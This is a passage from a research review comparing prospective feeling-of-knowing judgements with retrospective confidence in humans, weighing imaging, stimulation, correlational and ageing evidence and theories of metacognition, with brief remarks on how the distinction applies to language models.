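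In a direct comparison of the two judgements, the feeling of knowing came with more activity in the hippocampus, which is essential for memory, in areas that process faces, and in the medial parietal cortex. No medial prefrontal area differed. Confidence came with more activity in only one area, in the lower left lateral prefrontal cortex, which fits the proposal. But two other lateral prefrontal areas were more active when the feeling of knowing was high than when it was low, and neither varied with confidence. This difference between the judgements was clear for the area on the right (p < 0.005) and marginal for the one on the left (p < 0.07). The lateral prefrontal cortex was evidently involved in both judgements.

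Some of these differences may have little to do with prediction. By the time participants rated their confidence, they had seen the face twice more, and the brain often responds less to repeated pictures. They also took longer to judge their feeling of knowing (1.6 seconds, against 1.1 for confidence) and tried to recall the name during that time, so the extra hippocampal activity may reflect the attempt to recall it. Repetition cannot fully explain the differences, because activity in some of these areas also varied with the strength of the feeling of knowing.

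### Results pooled across studies

Vaccaro and Fleming (2018), in *Thinking about thinking*, combined the results of 47 imaging studies, which had 2,215 participants in total. Each study had reported the coordinates of its peaks, the points where an effect was strongest. The researchers blurred each peak into a small cloud to allow for uncertainty about its location, then looked for places where clouds from different studies overlapped more than they would if the peaks were scattered at random. They analysed prospective and retrospective judgements about memory separately. They also analysed judgements about decisions, most of which were visual, and all of these judgements were retrospective.

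| Judgements | Studies | Where peaks clustered |
|---|---|---|
| Prospective, about memory | 14 | Posterior medial frontal cortex; left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex; right insula |
| Retrospective, about memory | 17 | Left and right parahippocampal cortex; left inferior frontal gyrus |
| Retrospective, about decisions | 20 | Right anterior dorsolateral prefrontal cortex; posterior medial frontal cortex; right insula |

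Under the proposal, the first row should contain medial prefrontal clusters, and the other two rows should contain lateral or anterior ones. The first row includes a medial cluster near the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, where Modirrousta and Fellows's patients had damage. But it also includes the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe. The second row consists mainly of the parahippocampal cortex, a memory area in the temporal lobe. Its one frontal cluster is lateral, as predicted, but peaks only about 13 millimetres from the lateral cluster's peak for prospective judgements. For comparison, Chua and colleagues blurred their images by 8 millimetres before analysing them.

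The third row makes the medial cluster harder to interpret as prospective. One of the posterior medial frontal peaks for judgements about decisions is only about 9 millimetres from the peak for prospective judgements about memory, even though people made every judgement about a decision afterwards. The right anterior dorsolateral cluster fits the proposal best, but it appears only for decisions, not for retrospective judgements about memory, so it may have more to do with judging decisions than with judging after the event. Vaccaro and Fleming could not separate these explanations because they had no studies of prospective judgements about decisions.

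Vaccaro and Fleming also did not test the two memory maps against each other. Each map shows only the places where peaks clustered strongly enough to pass a statistical threshold, so comparing the maps by eye has the same weakness as Yoshida and colleagues' comparison of predictions with confidence. For example, suppose, as a simplification, that a region enters a map when at least five studies report a peak there. If six of the 14 prospective studies and four of the 17 retrospective ones do so, the region appears only in the prospective map, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 44% of the time. A direct test would repeatedly shuffle the labels "prospective" and "retrospective" among the studies and count how often the shuffled groups differed at least as much as the real ones. The groups are also small, as Vaccaro and Fleming mention 17 to 20 experiments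 as the usual minimum for a well-powered analysis of this kind.

The meta-analysis links a right parahippocampal peak to retrospective judgements. But Chua and colleagues found that a right temporal area less than 5 millimetres from that peak was more active during the feeling of knowing than during the comparison tasks, and was not more active during confidence ratings. This mismatch may arise because the pooled studies differed in their tasks as well as in the timing of the judgement. For example, people often rate their confidence straight after recognising something, so activity from recognition may have ended up in the retrospective map.

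The meta-analysis also provides little evidence about accuracy, the subject of the proposal. Most of the scans show where activity changes with the level of a judgement, such as between high and low confidence. People whose confidence is uninformative still give high and low ratings, and their brain activity may well differ between the two. Only 11 of the 47 studies examined metacognitive sensitivity, and their peaks did not cluster reliably anywhere. Vaccaro and Fleming attribute this to the small number of studies. *The neurological implications of metacognition*, a 2026 review, still relies on their meta-analysis for the overall picture and notes that findings vary considerably with the kind of self-monitoring studied.

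### Electrical recordings

Functional MRI measures blood oxygen, which changes over several seconds, so it cannot show how a judgement develops within its first second. Electrodes on the scalp record voltage quickly enough to show this. Researchers average the voltage over many trials, aligned to the moment a stimulus appears, to obtain an event-related potential. This shows when two conditions begin to differ, but only roughly where in the brain the difference arises.

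Irak, Soylu and Yavuz (2023), in *Comparing event-related potentials of retrospective and prospective metacognitive judgments*, recorded brain activity for both judgements in two memory tasks. One task used 30 general-knowledge questions, and the other used word pairs that participants had just studied. Both followed Hart's procedure, with a confidence rating added after each recall attempt. The analysis included recordings from 69 people.

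For word pairs, the voltage was higher for confidence than for the feeling of knowing from about 183 to 294 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared. For general knowledge, it was higher for the feeling of knowing, from about 280 to 450 milliseconds. Irak and colleagues conclude that the two judgements are distinct processes.

The recordings show an early difference, but the type of judgement may not have caused it. As in the patient studies of memory, the two judgements covered different sets of questions, so the comparison mixes the timing of the judgement with whether the person had recalled an answer. Participants were also seeing the failed questions for a second time when they rated their feeling of knowing. The voltage difference between the two judgements also reversed direction between the two tasks, whereas an effect of prediction itself should have had the same direction in both.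 The kind of memory matters as well. Elman, Klostermann and colleagues (2012), in *Neural correlates of metacognitive monitoring during episodic and semantic retrieval*, found with functional MRI that a strong feeling of knowing came with activity in the lower part of the posterior parietal cortex, and that this activity was greater for recently learned facts than for long-familiar ones.

### Which regions a judgement needs

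Scans and recordings show where and when activity varies with a judgement, but not whether the judgement depends on that activity. Vaccaro and Fleming point out that an area whose activity seems to follow confidence may really be following response time or stimulus difficulty, since people are usually faster and more confident on easy trials. Comparing the two judgements can also miss an area that both need, if it is equally active during both.

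Transcranial magnetic stimulation, which uses magnetic pulses to briefly disturb a patch of cortex in healthy people, comes closer to a lesion study. In an experiment that Fleming and Dolan relied on, stimulating the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex on both sides made people's confidence about shapes less informative but did not affect their accuracy. According to *Perceptual metacognition of human faces*, Bor and colleagues later failed to reproduce the effect, in 2017, and another later study, which stimulated further forward, found an improvement instead. In that paper's own experiment, stimulating the lateral prefrontal cortex impaired people's self-monitoring when they judged which way a face was turned, but not when they judged its emotion.

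In *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*, two monkeys made perceptual judgements and then wagered time on them. Stimulation pulses to a lateral prefrontal area made the wagers less informative when delivered during the judgement, but not when delivered during the wager. Some of the processing behind retrospective confidence may therefore happen before the animal expresses any confidence, so a scan of only the rating period could miss it.

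The best causal evidence about prospective judgement goes against the medial proposal. In *Identification and disruption of a neural mechanism for accumulating prospective metacognitive information* (2021), Miyamoto, Trudel and colleagues let people choose between two clouds of moving dots, then asked them which way most of the dots in the chosen cloud were moving. In one cloud the direction was hard to see, but a correct answer always earned a reward. In the other the direction was obvious, but a correct answer earned a reward only some of the time, with a probability indicated by the number of dots. Choosing the difficult cloud was a bet on one's own ability. The researchers rotated the motion by 90 degrees after the choice so that people could not settle on their answer in advance.

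In scans of 23 people, activity in the left anterior lateral prefrontal cortex tracked the chance of answering the difficult cloud correctly, whether or not the person chose it. Activity rose faster when they chose it, and people whose activity showed a larger difference in speed made better choices (r = 0.58). The ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked the chance of success later, while people were judging the motion, but not while they were choosing a cloud. The researchers then stimulated the lateral area in eight other people. Their choices became worse, but they judged the motion as accurately as before, and the difference between these two effects was significant (p = 0.030). Stimulating the top of the head had no significant effect on either, though an experiment with eight people could easily miss an effect.

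This is strong evidence that a lateral area can be necessary for a prospective judgement, even in such a small group. The same area may not be necessary for a feeling of knowing, because the participants in Miyamoto and colleagues' experiment could see the dots while they predicted their success, whereas someone with a feeling of knowing has searched memory and failed to find the answer. Otomo and Kawachi (2026) point out in *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments* that experiments on prospective judgement differ a good deal in how much people know about the task when they predict their performance. Miyamoto and colleagues also did not ask for confidence after the answer, so the lateral area might serve both prospective and retrospective judgements.

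Saccenti, Moro and colleagues (2024), in *Neural correlates of metacognition*, reviewed 25 brain stimulation studies and concluded that both kinds of judgement depend on roughly the same areas. These are the anterior and lateral prefrontal cortex, for memory as well as perception, and areas further back, including the precuneus in the medial parietal cortex. The researchers recommend the ventromedial prefrontal cortex as a target for future studies. Magnetic pulses reach this region poorly and can be uncomfortable there, so most studies have stimulated sites where they could detect a lateral contribution but not a medial one.

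Saccenti, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation over the Orbitofrontal Cortex Enhances Self-Reported Confidence*, aimed a weak electric current at the orbitofrontal cortex, part of which belongs to the ventromedial region, while 20 people judged which of two boxes held more dots. Compared with a sham session, the current made people more confident and their confidence less informative, but did not change their accuracy. If the current acted on the intended region, an area supposed to support prospective judgements also affects retrospective confidence. But the electrodes were five centimetres square and sat on the forehead, so the current may also have disturbed the anterior prefrontal cortex. Fleming and Dolan's proposal would predict the same result from disturbing that area.

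## How the two judgements relate in healthy people

If a single mechanism produced both judgements, people who are good at predicting whether they will answer correctly should also tend to be good at judging afterwards whether they did. Patient groups are too small and too varied to test this. With healthy volunteers, researchers can score each person on both judgements and correlate the scores. They can also test whether people who monitor one kind of task well monitor other kinds well, and whether that depends on whether they make the judgement before or after answering.

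### Correlations between the judgements

Early studies of memory found only weak links between different metacognitive judgements. Leonesio and Nelson compared several in 1990 and found correlations of 0.12 to 0.19, according to *Is there more to metamemory?* (McDonough, Enam and colleagues, 2021). Kelemen, Frost and Weaver tested people twice, a week apart, on four judgements: ease of learning, judgements of learning, feeling of knowing, and how well they had understood a text (*Individual differences in metacognition*, 2000). Memory and average confidence were stable across weeks and tasks, but metacognitive accuracy was not.

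The instability from week to week is the bigger problem. If a person's accuracy in feeling of knowing barely predicts the same person's accuracy a week later, it can hardly predict their accuracy on a different judgement. The four judgements also did not include retrospective confidence.

*Metacognition about the past and future* (Fleming, Massoni and colleagues, 2016) compared predictions directly with confidence. The researchers analysed 39 people, who completed 200 trials of choosing which of two circles held more dots. The difference in dots was first set so that each person would be right about 71% of the time, then kept constant. Participants rated their confidence from 50% to 100% after every choice, and before every fifth trial they used the same scale to predict whether they would get it right. The payment rule rewarded honest ratings, because someone who gave a rating of p when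 their true chance of success was s could expect to earn 2ps − p² points, which is highest when p equals s.

People who were overconfident in their predictions also tended to be overconfident afterwards (r = 0.43). Metacognitive sensitivity, measured by AUROC, was not significantly correlated between the two judgements (r = −0.25, p = 0.13).

The lack of a correlation between prospective and retrospective sensitivity is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. When difficulty never changes, a sensible person might predict the same chance of success every time, which gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The group's prospective AUROC was in fact no better than 0.5. Each person also made only 40 predictions, about 13 of them before trials they got wrong. With so few trials, the AUROC of someone with no sensitivity would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.1. Most of the differences between people's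 prospective scores were therefore probably noise, which would not correlate with their retrospective scores. The correlation between prospective and retrospective overconfidence may also mean little, because some people may prefer high numbers whatever they are rating.

McDonough and colleagues found much higher correlations in a much larger group of 329 students. The students learned pairs of words, pairs of pictures, and pictures paired with words, in 12 blocks of 20 pairs, and made only one kind of judgement in each block. In some blocks they gave a feeling of knowing after each attempt at recall, and in others they rated their confidence after choosing from five options. The accuracy scores for these two judgements correlated at 0.71 to 0.75.

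The researchers then compared a statistical model with one general monitoring ability against a model with two, one for judgements made during study and one for judgements made during retrieval. The two-ability model fitted better. It groups feeling of knowing with retrospective confidence, even though the first is a prediction and the second an evaluation. So if there is a boundary, it may lie between studying and retrieving rather than between predicting and evaluating. The two supposed abilities correlated at 0.91, however, so any separation between them is slight.

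These correlations are probably inflated. Each person's score combined the slope linking their ratings to recognition with an intercept, which in this kind of model mostly reflects how many pairs they recognised. People with good memories would therefore score well on every judgement. Two results suggest such a problem. Scores for the same judgement on different materials correlated at 0.98 or more, which is implausibly high for separate psychological measurements. Confidence also scored as the least accurate of the four judgements, whereas most experiments find it more accurate than predictions. Irak and colleagues scored feeling of knowing and confidence separately in 82 people and found correlations between them of no more than 0.13.

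### What each judgement draws on

Fleming, Massoni and colleagues also examined what influenced each rating. Confidence depended mainly on the trial just finished. It was about four percentage points higher after a correct choice than after an error, and higher after a fast choice than after a slow one. It also depended slightly on the previous rating. When that rating was ten points higher, the current one tended to be about 1.4 points higher.

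Predictions followed the person's last four confidence ratings and their previous prediction. Whether the person had actually been right on those trials mattered little once the researchers took confidence into account. A simple learning rule described the pattern:

new prediction = old prediction + 0.23 × (latest confidence − old prediction)

Someone who had predicted 70% and then felt 90% sure of a choice would raise the prediction to about 75%. A version of the rule that used actual successes and failures fitted the data less well. This makes sense because participants received no feedback during the main experiment, so they had little to base their predictions on except how sure they had felt.

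Predicting from average past confidence could explain both correlations. An overconfident person bases predictions on overconfident ratings, so the two biases go together. But that average contains almost no information about whether the next trial will go well, so the predictions have no sensitivity.

Otomo and Kawachi found a similar pattern in 26 people who looked for a faint target among striped patches. When a person's confidence after a trial was one standard deviation higher, the odds that they had been right were 1.82 times as high. For predictions about a single trial, the odds were only 1.07 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had set the difficulty so that people would be right about 71% of the time. From that level, the increases in odds correspond to about 82% correct for confidence and 72% for predictions. However, people who made higher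 predictions on average also performed better overall.

In both experiments, people made predictions before they saw the stimulus, whereas a feeling of knowing follows a search for the answer. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about how the feeling of knowing arises, and they overestimate how much accuracy people gain from answering.

### What people gain by answering

Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń (2016), in *But I Was So Sure!*, separated the effect of seeing the problem from the effect of answering it. Participants worked on an anagram for 20 seconds. A word then appeared for about a third of a second, and they said whether it was the solution. The wrong words were hard to reject because they shared all but one or two letters with the solution, as "senator" does with "toaster". One group rated their confidence before seeing the word, another after seeing it but before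 responding, and a third after responding. The scale had four steps, from "I am guessing" to "I am very confident". The analysis covered 86 people with up to 30 anagrams each.

The table shows what the researchers' regression implies for a typical participant.

| When participants rated confidence | Rise in the odds of being right per step | Right when "guessing" | Right when "very confident" |
|---|---|---|---|
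| Before seeing the word | 1.34 times | 65% | 82% |
| After seeing the word, before responding | 1.49 times | 65% | 86% |
| After responding | 1.88 times | 53% | 88% |

Confidence ratings were most informative when people gave them after responding. The lowest ratings contributed most to the difference. People who said before responding that they were guessing were right about 65% of the time, but those who said so afterwards were right about half the time, as expected from guessing. Answering may have helped people mainly to recognise when they did not know. Siedlecka and colleagues suggest that people may also be more cautious when they rate themselves in advance, and so call some fairly good hunches guesses.

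The benefit of responding is uncertain. The difference between the first group and the third was clear (p = 0.003), but the second and third groups, which differed only in whether they had responded, were barely distinguishable (p = 0.046). Both tests were one-sided, and a two-sided test of the second comparison would have given about 0.09. Siedlecka and colleagues suspect that people in the second group had already decided when they saw the word and were holding back the response. In that case the experiment measured the benefit of carrying out a decision, and the benefit of reaching one could be larger.

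Answering a question gives a person new information, including the answer itself and how quickly it came. Someone who has said "Jupiter" can check that answer against what else they know about Jupiter, whereas someone who has only a feeling of knowing may have no answer to check. Speed is informative because easy retrieval and quick decisions usually accompany correct answers. Siedlecka and colleagues cite an experiment in which faster decisions came with higher confidence even when the strength of the evidence was fixed, which suggests that people treat speed itself as evidence.

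People can also notice their own slips. The brain continues to process a stimulus while the hand is moving, and people sometimes change their response partway through. After a wrong key press, error-related electrical activity in the brain accompanies lower confidence. Preparing a movement may also affect confidence. In another experiment that Siedlecka and colleagues describe, magnetic stimulation of the premotor area for the unchosen response made people less confident in the response they had chosen.

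Answering first does not always make people's judgements of their performance more accurate. In Chua and colleagues' experiment with names and faces, the two judgements were about equally accurate. The past can also be easier to judge than the future for reasons unrelated to self-monitoring. Fleming, Massoni and colleagues describe a study in which people estimated the chance that IBM's share price had risen last week or would rise next week. They were more accurate about last week, even though they were not judging their own performance.

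### Whether good self-monitoring carries over

The third claim about people, that the two judgements differ in domain generality, comes from research that mostly measured only one of them. *Relating inter-individual differences in metacognitive performance on different perceptual tasks* (Song, Kanai and colleagues, 2011) tested retrospective confidence in two visual tasks, one about contrast and one about orientation. Fleming and Dolan report that metacognitive accuracy correlated at 0.71 between the tasks, whereas performance correlated at only 0.05. People therefore differed in something other than how well they could see, but because both tasks were visual, the result doesn't show whether that difference extends beyond vision.

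Studies disagree on whether metacognitive accuracy for vision and for memory are correlated. McCurdy and colleagues (2013) found that they were, but that they were related to different parts of the brain. According to Fleming and colleagues in their study of patients with prefrontal lesions, people with more grey matter in the anterior prefrontal cortex had more accurate confidence about what they saw, while the relevant area for confidence about memory was in the medial parietal cortex. Baird and colleagues (2013) found no correlation. They associated accurate confidence about perception with lateral networks in the anterior prefrontal cortex, and accurate confidence about memory with medial ones.

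All of these judgements were retrospective, so the difference between medial and lateral areas in Baird and colleagues' results reflects the material people judged rather than the timing of their judgements.

The behavioural evidence was evenly split by 2018, when Vaccaro and Fleming cited five studies in which good self-monitoring carried over between tasks and five that supported separate abilities. When researchers pooled such studies, the accuracy of people's confidence correlated across senses but not between perception and memory.

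Larger samples have since strengthened the case that retrospective confidence is partly general. In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, 181 participants made two-choice decisions in four tasks, which tested memory for recent events, general knowledge, executive function and vision. McDonough and colleagues report that a component shared across the tasks accounted for 7% to 48% of the differences between people, depending on the task. In *Metacognitive Ability and the Precision of Confidence* (2022), metacognitive ability on a general-knowledge test correlated at 0.40 with that on a recognition test (95% interval 0.20 to 0.60). Some people seem to judge their own answers better than others do across different tasks, but most of the variation on any one task has other causes.

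Only two studies appear to have measured both judgements in healthy people across more than one domain, and both compared two kinds of memory. Episodic memory holds events and recently learned material, such as a list of word pairs, while semantic memory holds general knowledge. *Metacognitive domain specificity in feeling-of-knowing but not retrospective confidence* (Mazancieux, Dinze and colleagues, 2020) tested 100 people on both kinds of memory. People whose confidence was informative about one kind tended to have confidence that was informative about the other. The same correlation was not significant for feeling of knowing.

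Irak and colleagues drew the same conclusion from their 82 participants, but their data support it only for bias. People who were overconfident about their answers in one memory task tended to be overconfident in the other (r = 0.26), but feeling of knowing showed no such link. Metacognitive efficiency (meta-d'/d') did not correlate significantly between tasks for either judgement. They mention a significant correlation in efficiency for confidence in their discussion, but report none in their results.

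So one study directly supports the claim that feeling of knowing is specific to a domain while confidence is general, and a correlation in bias from another study also supports it. The other evidence that confidence is general comes from studies that didn't measure feeling of knowing, so it can't show that confidence is the more general of the two.

### How noisy scores can imitate a dissociation

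A measure's reliability is the correlation between two sets of scores from the same people on the same test. It is 1 if the scores contain no noise and 0 if they contain nothing else. Noise in either of two measures pulls the correlation between them towards zero, by an amount that a standard formula gives:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

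Suppose both judgements are equally general, each with a true correlation of 0.60 between episodic and semantic memory. Suppose also that confidence has a reliability of 0.70 in each domain, while feeling of knowing has a reliability of only 0.20, perhaps because people make fewer such judgements.

| | Confidence | Feeling of knowing |
|---|---|---|
| True correlation between domains | 0.60 | 0.60 |
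| Reliability in each domain | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Expected observed correlation | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Chance of a significant result with 100 people | 99% | 22% |

A researcher would almost certainly find a significant correlation for confidence and would probably miss the one for feeling of knowing. That result would suggest, wrongly in this case, that only confidence is general. Testing whether the two correlations differ would not solve the problem, because noise makes the observed correlations differ, and with 100 people the test would detect that difference more often than not.

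The same formula applies to correlations between the judgements. If people's true abilities at feeling of knowing and confidence also correlated at 0.60, we would expect to observe a correlation of 0.60 × √(0.20 × 0.70), or about 0.22. A study with 40 people would usually fail to detect a correlation that small and might report that the two abilities are unrelated.

In practice, reliabilities are often low. Rahnev found that task performance had a reliability of 0.84 over 400 trials, but no measure of metacognition that corrects for performance exceeded 0.5. Rahnev suggests that low reliability may explain why some earlier studies found no correlations between domains. *Stability and consistency of metamemory judgments within a session* describes a study in which people's feeling-of-knowing ratings correlated across a week but the accuracy of those ratings, measured by gamma, did not. It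 also describes a study in which the accuracy of retrospective confidence was unreliable over two weeks, so confidence will not always have the advantage it has in the example.

Feeling of knowing is especially hard to measure with Hart's procedure, which leaves few items to judge. In Irak and colleagues' experiment, each person judged on average about 21 general-knowledge questions and 25 word pairs. Participants recognised 89% of the word pairs, so a typical person's score depended on perhaps three to five recognition failures, and one more lucky guess could change it a great deal. The lack of a correlation between scores like these is weak evidence that the underlying abilities are separate.

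Running the formula backwards to estimate the true correlation can produce impossible answers. Fleming and Dolan cite a reliability of 0.69 for metacognitive accuracy, from comparing two halves of the same data. If both of Song and colleagues' tasks had that reliability, their observed correlation of 0.71 would imply a true correlation of 1.03, above the maximum of 1. Either chance raised the observed correlation or the reliability was higher in their experiment. It is better to collect enough judgements of each type to make the scores reliable, and to report the reliabilities alongside the correlations.

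### Ageing and the two kinds of memory

Studies of older people don't need a reliable score for each person, because they compare average accuracy between groups. Morson, Moulin and Souchay (2015), in *Selective deficits in episodic feeling of knowing in ageing*, report that older people's feeling of knowing is impaired for episodic memory in particular. Irak and colleagues cite earlier studies that found the same contrast between episodic and semantic memory in older adults and in people with Alzheimer's disease, frontal lobe lesions or schizophrenia. If age can make the feeling of knowing less accurate for new word pairs but not for general knowledge, the two judgements probably depend on partly different information. When people can't recall a recently learned word, they may still remember something about studying it, whereas they have no such moment to remember for a general-knowledge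 question. Older people may remember less about studying the word.

However, the same contrast appears in retrospective confidence. Meunier-Duperray, Mazancieux and colleagues (2025), in *Does age affect metacognition?*, measured confidence in 443 people aged 18 to 79 on tests of episodic memory, semantic memory, executive function and vision. With age, metacognitive efficiency fell for episodic memory, rose for semantic memory, and did not change for the other two. If the effects of ageing show that feeling of knowing is domain-specific, they show the same for confidence.

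## Explanations of the human pattern and the predictions they give for models

Older people's feeling of knowing may become less accurate for new word pairs because they remember less about studying them, not because they are worse at monitoring their memory. The patient studies are ambiguous in the same way, since an injury could damage either the process that judges what a person knows or the information that process uses. Psychologists disagree about what that information is, and their theories imply different ways in which prospective and retrospective judgements could dissociate.

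### The basis of a feeling of knowing

Hart believed that people have a monitor that directly detects whether an answer is in memory, an idea known as direct access. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares this to a computer's directory, where a user can check whether a file exists without opening it. Such a monitor would spare people long searches for things they never learned. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) offers a modern version, in which memory stores each item's content separately from a key that serves as its address. If a question matches a key, the answer is probably stored, even when the person can't retrieve it.

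On this theory, the feeling of knowing should depend on whether the right answer is in memory, but experiments suggest that other things matter more. Koriat and Levy-Sadot describe studies by Reder in which people judged how common words were and later saw some of them in general-knowledge questions. Seeing the words earlier made people more likely to think, at first glance, that they knew the answer, but no more likely to recall or recognise it. Schwartz and Metcalfe found that showing people the answer in advance generally did not strengthen the feeling of knowing. In arithmetic, practice with 25 + 39 made people more likely to judge that they knew the answer to 25 × 39, a problem they had not seen before. These results support the cue-familiarity account, in which a feeling of knowing reflects how familiar the question seems.

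In Koriat's own theory, the accessibility account, people judge whether they know an answer by how much comes to mind as they search for it, and how easily, whether or not what comes to mind is correct. In one experiment, 30 students saw a string of four consonants for one second and then named ink colours for 18 seconds. They reported as many of the letters as they could, rated their chance of recognising the string among eight options, and then took that test. Their average rating rose from 18% when they reported no letters to 88% when they reported four. For a given number of correct letters, each additional wrong letter also tended to raise the rating, although it lowered the chance of recognising the string.

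The ratings were still informative, because 89% of the letters students reported were correct. The number of letters they reported predicted recognition about as well as the ratings did, with a gamma of 0.58 against 0.55. So people may predict their memory fairly well without any access to what is stored, as long as most of what comes to mind is correct.

Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, tested what happens when most of what comes to mind is wrong. He gave 36 students 95 general-knowledge questions, many of them chosen to mislead. The feeling of knowing predicted recognition with a gamma of 0.69 on questions that most students who answered got right, but gamma was −0.05 on questions that most got wrong. The contrast remained for only the questions that students had left blank (0.50 against −0.05). If the feeling of knowing came from detecting the right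 answer in memory, it should not fail just because a question brings wrong answers to mind.

One result of the experiment does fit direct access. Students who had given an answer rated their chance of recognising the right one at 95% on average if their answer was correct and 84% if it was wrong, so they had some idea which answers were right. Koriat suggests the students judged this by how easily an answer came to mind, since correct answers usually come faster.

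The cue-familiarity and accessibility explanations can both be true. Koriat and Levy-Sadot propose that a familiar question prompts people to search their memory, and that what they find then affects their feeling of knowing. They asked 40 students questions about familiar and unfamiliar things, with many or few candidate answers. For example, most people can think of more composers than choreographers, and *Swan Lake* is a more familiar ballet than *The Legend of Joseph*. Students' average rating was 49% for familiar things and 33% for unfamiliar ones. More candidates raised the rating mainly when the thing was familiar. This also explains why the question about Yale produced a strong feeling of knowing, since the name is familiar and several states come to mind. Participants who couldn't name a state gave themselves a 45% chance of recognising the right one, but only 8% did.

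### The basis of confidence

Theories of confidence usually start from a two-choice decision. Suppose a person must say whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right. Rightward motion produces internal evidence that averages +1, and leftward motion produces evidence that averages −1, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The person answers "right" whenever the evidence, x, is positive, and is correct 84% of the time. If the two directions are equally common, then

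probability of rightward motion = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x))

If the evidence is 0.5, the person answers "right" and has a 73% chance of being correct. On a first-order account, that 73% is also their confidence. This account implies that confidence can never fall below 50%, because any evidence that favoured "left" would have made the person answer "left". But people often realise, straight after pressing a key, that they pressed the wrong one.

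*Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) explains this with two variables. The decision variable, X_act, determines the answer, and the evaluation variable, X_conf, informs the confidence rating. They are the same in a first-order system, but in a second-order system they are separate, usually correlated readings of the same situation. The person in the second case uses X_conf to judge whether their action was right, much as they would judge someone else's decision.

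Suppose that X_act is 0.5, so the person answers "right", while X_conf is −1.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the two have the same amount of noise and that their noise is unrelated. By itself, an X_conf of −1.5 would imply only a 5% chance that the dots were moving right. But the person also knows that they answered "right", and that their answers are correct 84% of the time. The odds that the answer is correct are therefore

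e^(−3) × (0.84 / 0.16) = 0.26

which is a probability of 21%. The person has detected a probable error. X_act could not have revealed it, because the sign of X_act is what produced the answer.

A simpler, postdecisional model can also explain how people detect errors. The person keeps collecting evidence after deciding and adds it to the earlier evidence. If the earlier evidence was 0.5 and the new evidence is −1.5, the total is −1 and confidence in "right" falls to 12%. Noticing a mistake therefore shows that confidence depended on something beyond the original decision variable, but not that a separate process evaluated the decision.

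Fleming and Daw's second-order model also predicts that a person's own action affects their confidence, because the action carries information about X_act. Confidence ratings should therefore be more informative, and lower on average, after an action than before it. Fleming and Daw cite an anagram experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues as confirmation. They came across it after running their simulations, and the relevant comparison was barely significant. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two more experiments in which metacognitive efficiency was higher when people had information about their own action, but average confidence fell as predicted in only one of them.

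Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, apply the distinction to language models and argue from experiments on two models that language models have a second-order architecture. They treat the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer as X_act, and look for the evaluation variable, X_eval, at the line break right after the answer. They argue that if the program always picks the most probable token, a first-order system could not conclude that it had made a mistake.

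That argument strictly holds only for a choice between two options. On an open question, the most probable answer may have a probability of only 30%. A first-order system could then judge that its answer was probably wrong, but could not prefer a different one. This second claim strictly holds only for one-token answers, because choosing the most probable token at each step does not always produce the most probable answer overall.

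### Dissociations that each account allows

The direct-access account easily explains a double dissociation. If one process detects stored answers and another evaluates retrieved ones, an injury could damage either alone. The account also predicts that people with poor recall but an intact monitor will have an accurate feeling of knowing. However, it does not explain well the mistakes healthy people make about misleading questions, so it is an unpromising explanation of what happens in patients.

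The cue familiarity theory also allows feeling of knowing and confidence to dissociate. Someone who no longer senses which questions are familiar should have an inaccurate feeling of knowing, but the accuracy of their confidence should suffer less because the answer provides other information. Someone who can't tell how well an answer fits a question should show the reverse. The theory doesn't specify whether one process or two would use these cues.

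A clean separation between prospective and retrospective judgements is harder to explain on Koriat's accessibility account. Koriat rejects a monitor that is independent of the search, and holds that the ease with which information comes to mind affects both judgements. Damage that brings wrong information to mind should therefore impair both, as misleading questions do in healthy people. In an earlier experiment by Koriat, English speakers chose translations for words from unrelated languages. They were more confident in correct choices on items that most people got right, and in incorrect choices on items that most people got wrong. The judgements could still dissociate if an injury reduced the fragments that come to mind during a failed search without affecting how quickly complete answers arrive.

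A strict first-order account of confidence also implies that confidence can't become less informative while decisions stay as good as before, because both depend on the same variable. But Fleming and colleagues found this dissociation in patients with prefrontal damage, whose confidence in their judgments about dots was less informative than normal, though their accuracy was not impaired.

In the second-order model, such a loss can occur because the evaluation variable becomes noisier or because it becomes too closely correlated with the decision variable. In the second case, X_conf repeats the errors in X_act and so can't expose them, even if it is just as precise as before. The model also allows confidence to be more informative than the decision, so that meta-d'/d' exceeds 1. But it explains little about the feeling of knowing, because the person in the model has evidence about both possible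 answers, whereas someone with a feeling of knowing may have no answer in mind.

### One monitor with opposite impairments

A single process can produce a double dissociation if different information reaches it before and after the answer. In a hypothetical example, one monitor uses two independent cues, each normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong answers. The familiarity of the question is available both before and after the answer, while the fit between question and answer is available only afterwards.

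Here d' is the distance between a cue's average for questions that the person gets right and its average for those they get wrong, in standard deviations. It is 0.74 for familiarity and 0.95 for answer fit. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

AUROC = Φ(d' / √2)

Before the answer, the monitor can use only familiarity, so AUROC is Φ(0.74 / √2), or 0.70. Afterwards it can use both cues. If it weights them optimally, their combined d' is √(0.74² + 0.95²), or 1.20, and AUROC is 0.80.

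| | AUROC before the answer | AUROC after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues intact | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Familiarity lost | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Answer fit lost | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Losing familiarity reduces the prospective judgement to chance and barely affects confidence, while losing answer fit impairs only confidence. The first pattern resembles that of Schnyer and colleagues' patients, and the second resembles that of Pannu, Kaszniak and Rapcsak's patients, yet the same monitor makes every judgement in the example.

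The table assumes that the monitor stops using a cue that no longer carries information. If the damage instead replaced the cue with random noise and the monitor kept its old weights, AUROC after the answer would fall to 0.70 if familiarity was the damaged cue and to 0.63 if answer fit was. The two kinds of damage would still have opposite effects. This matters for experiments on models because ablation replaces a cue with its average, whereas other interventions add noise.

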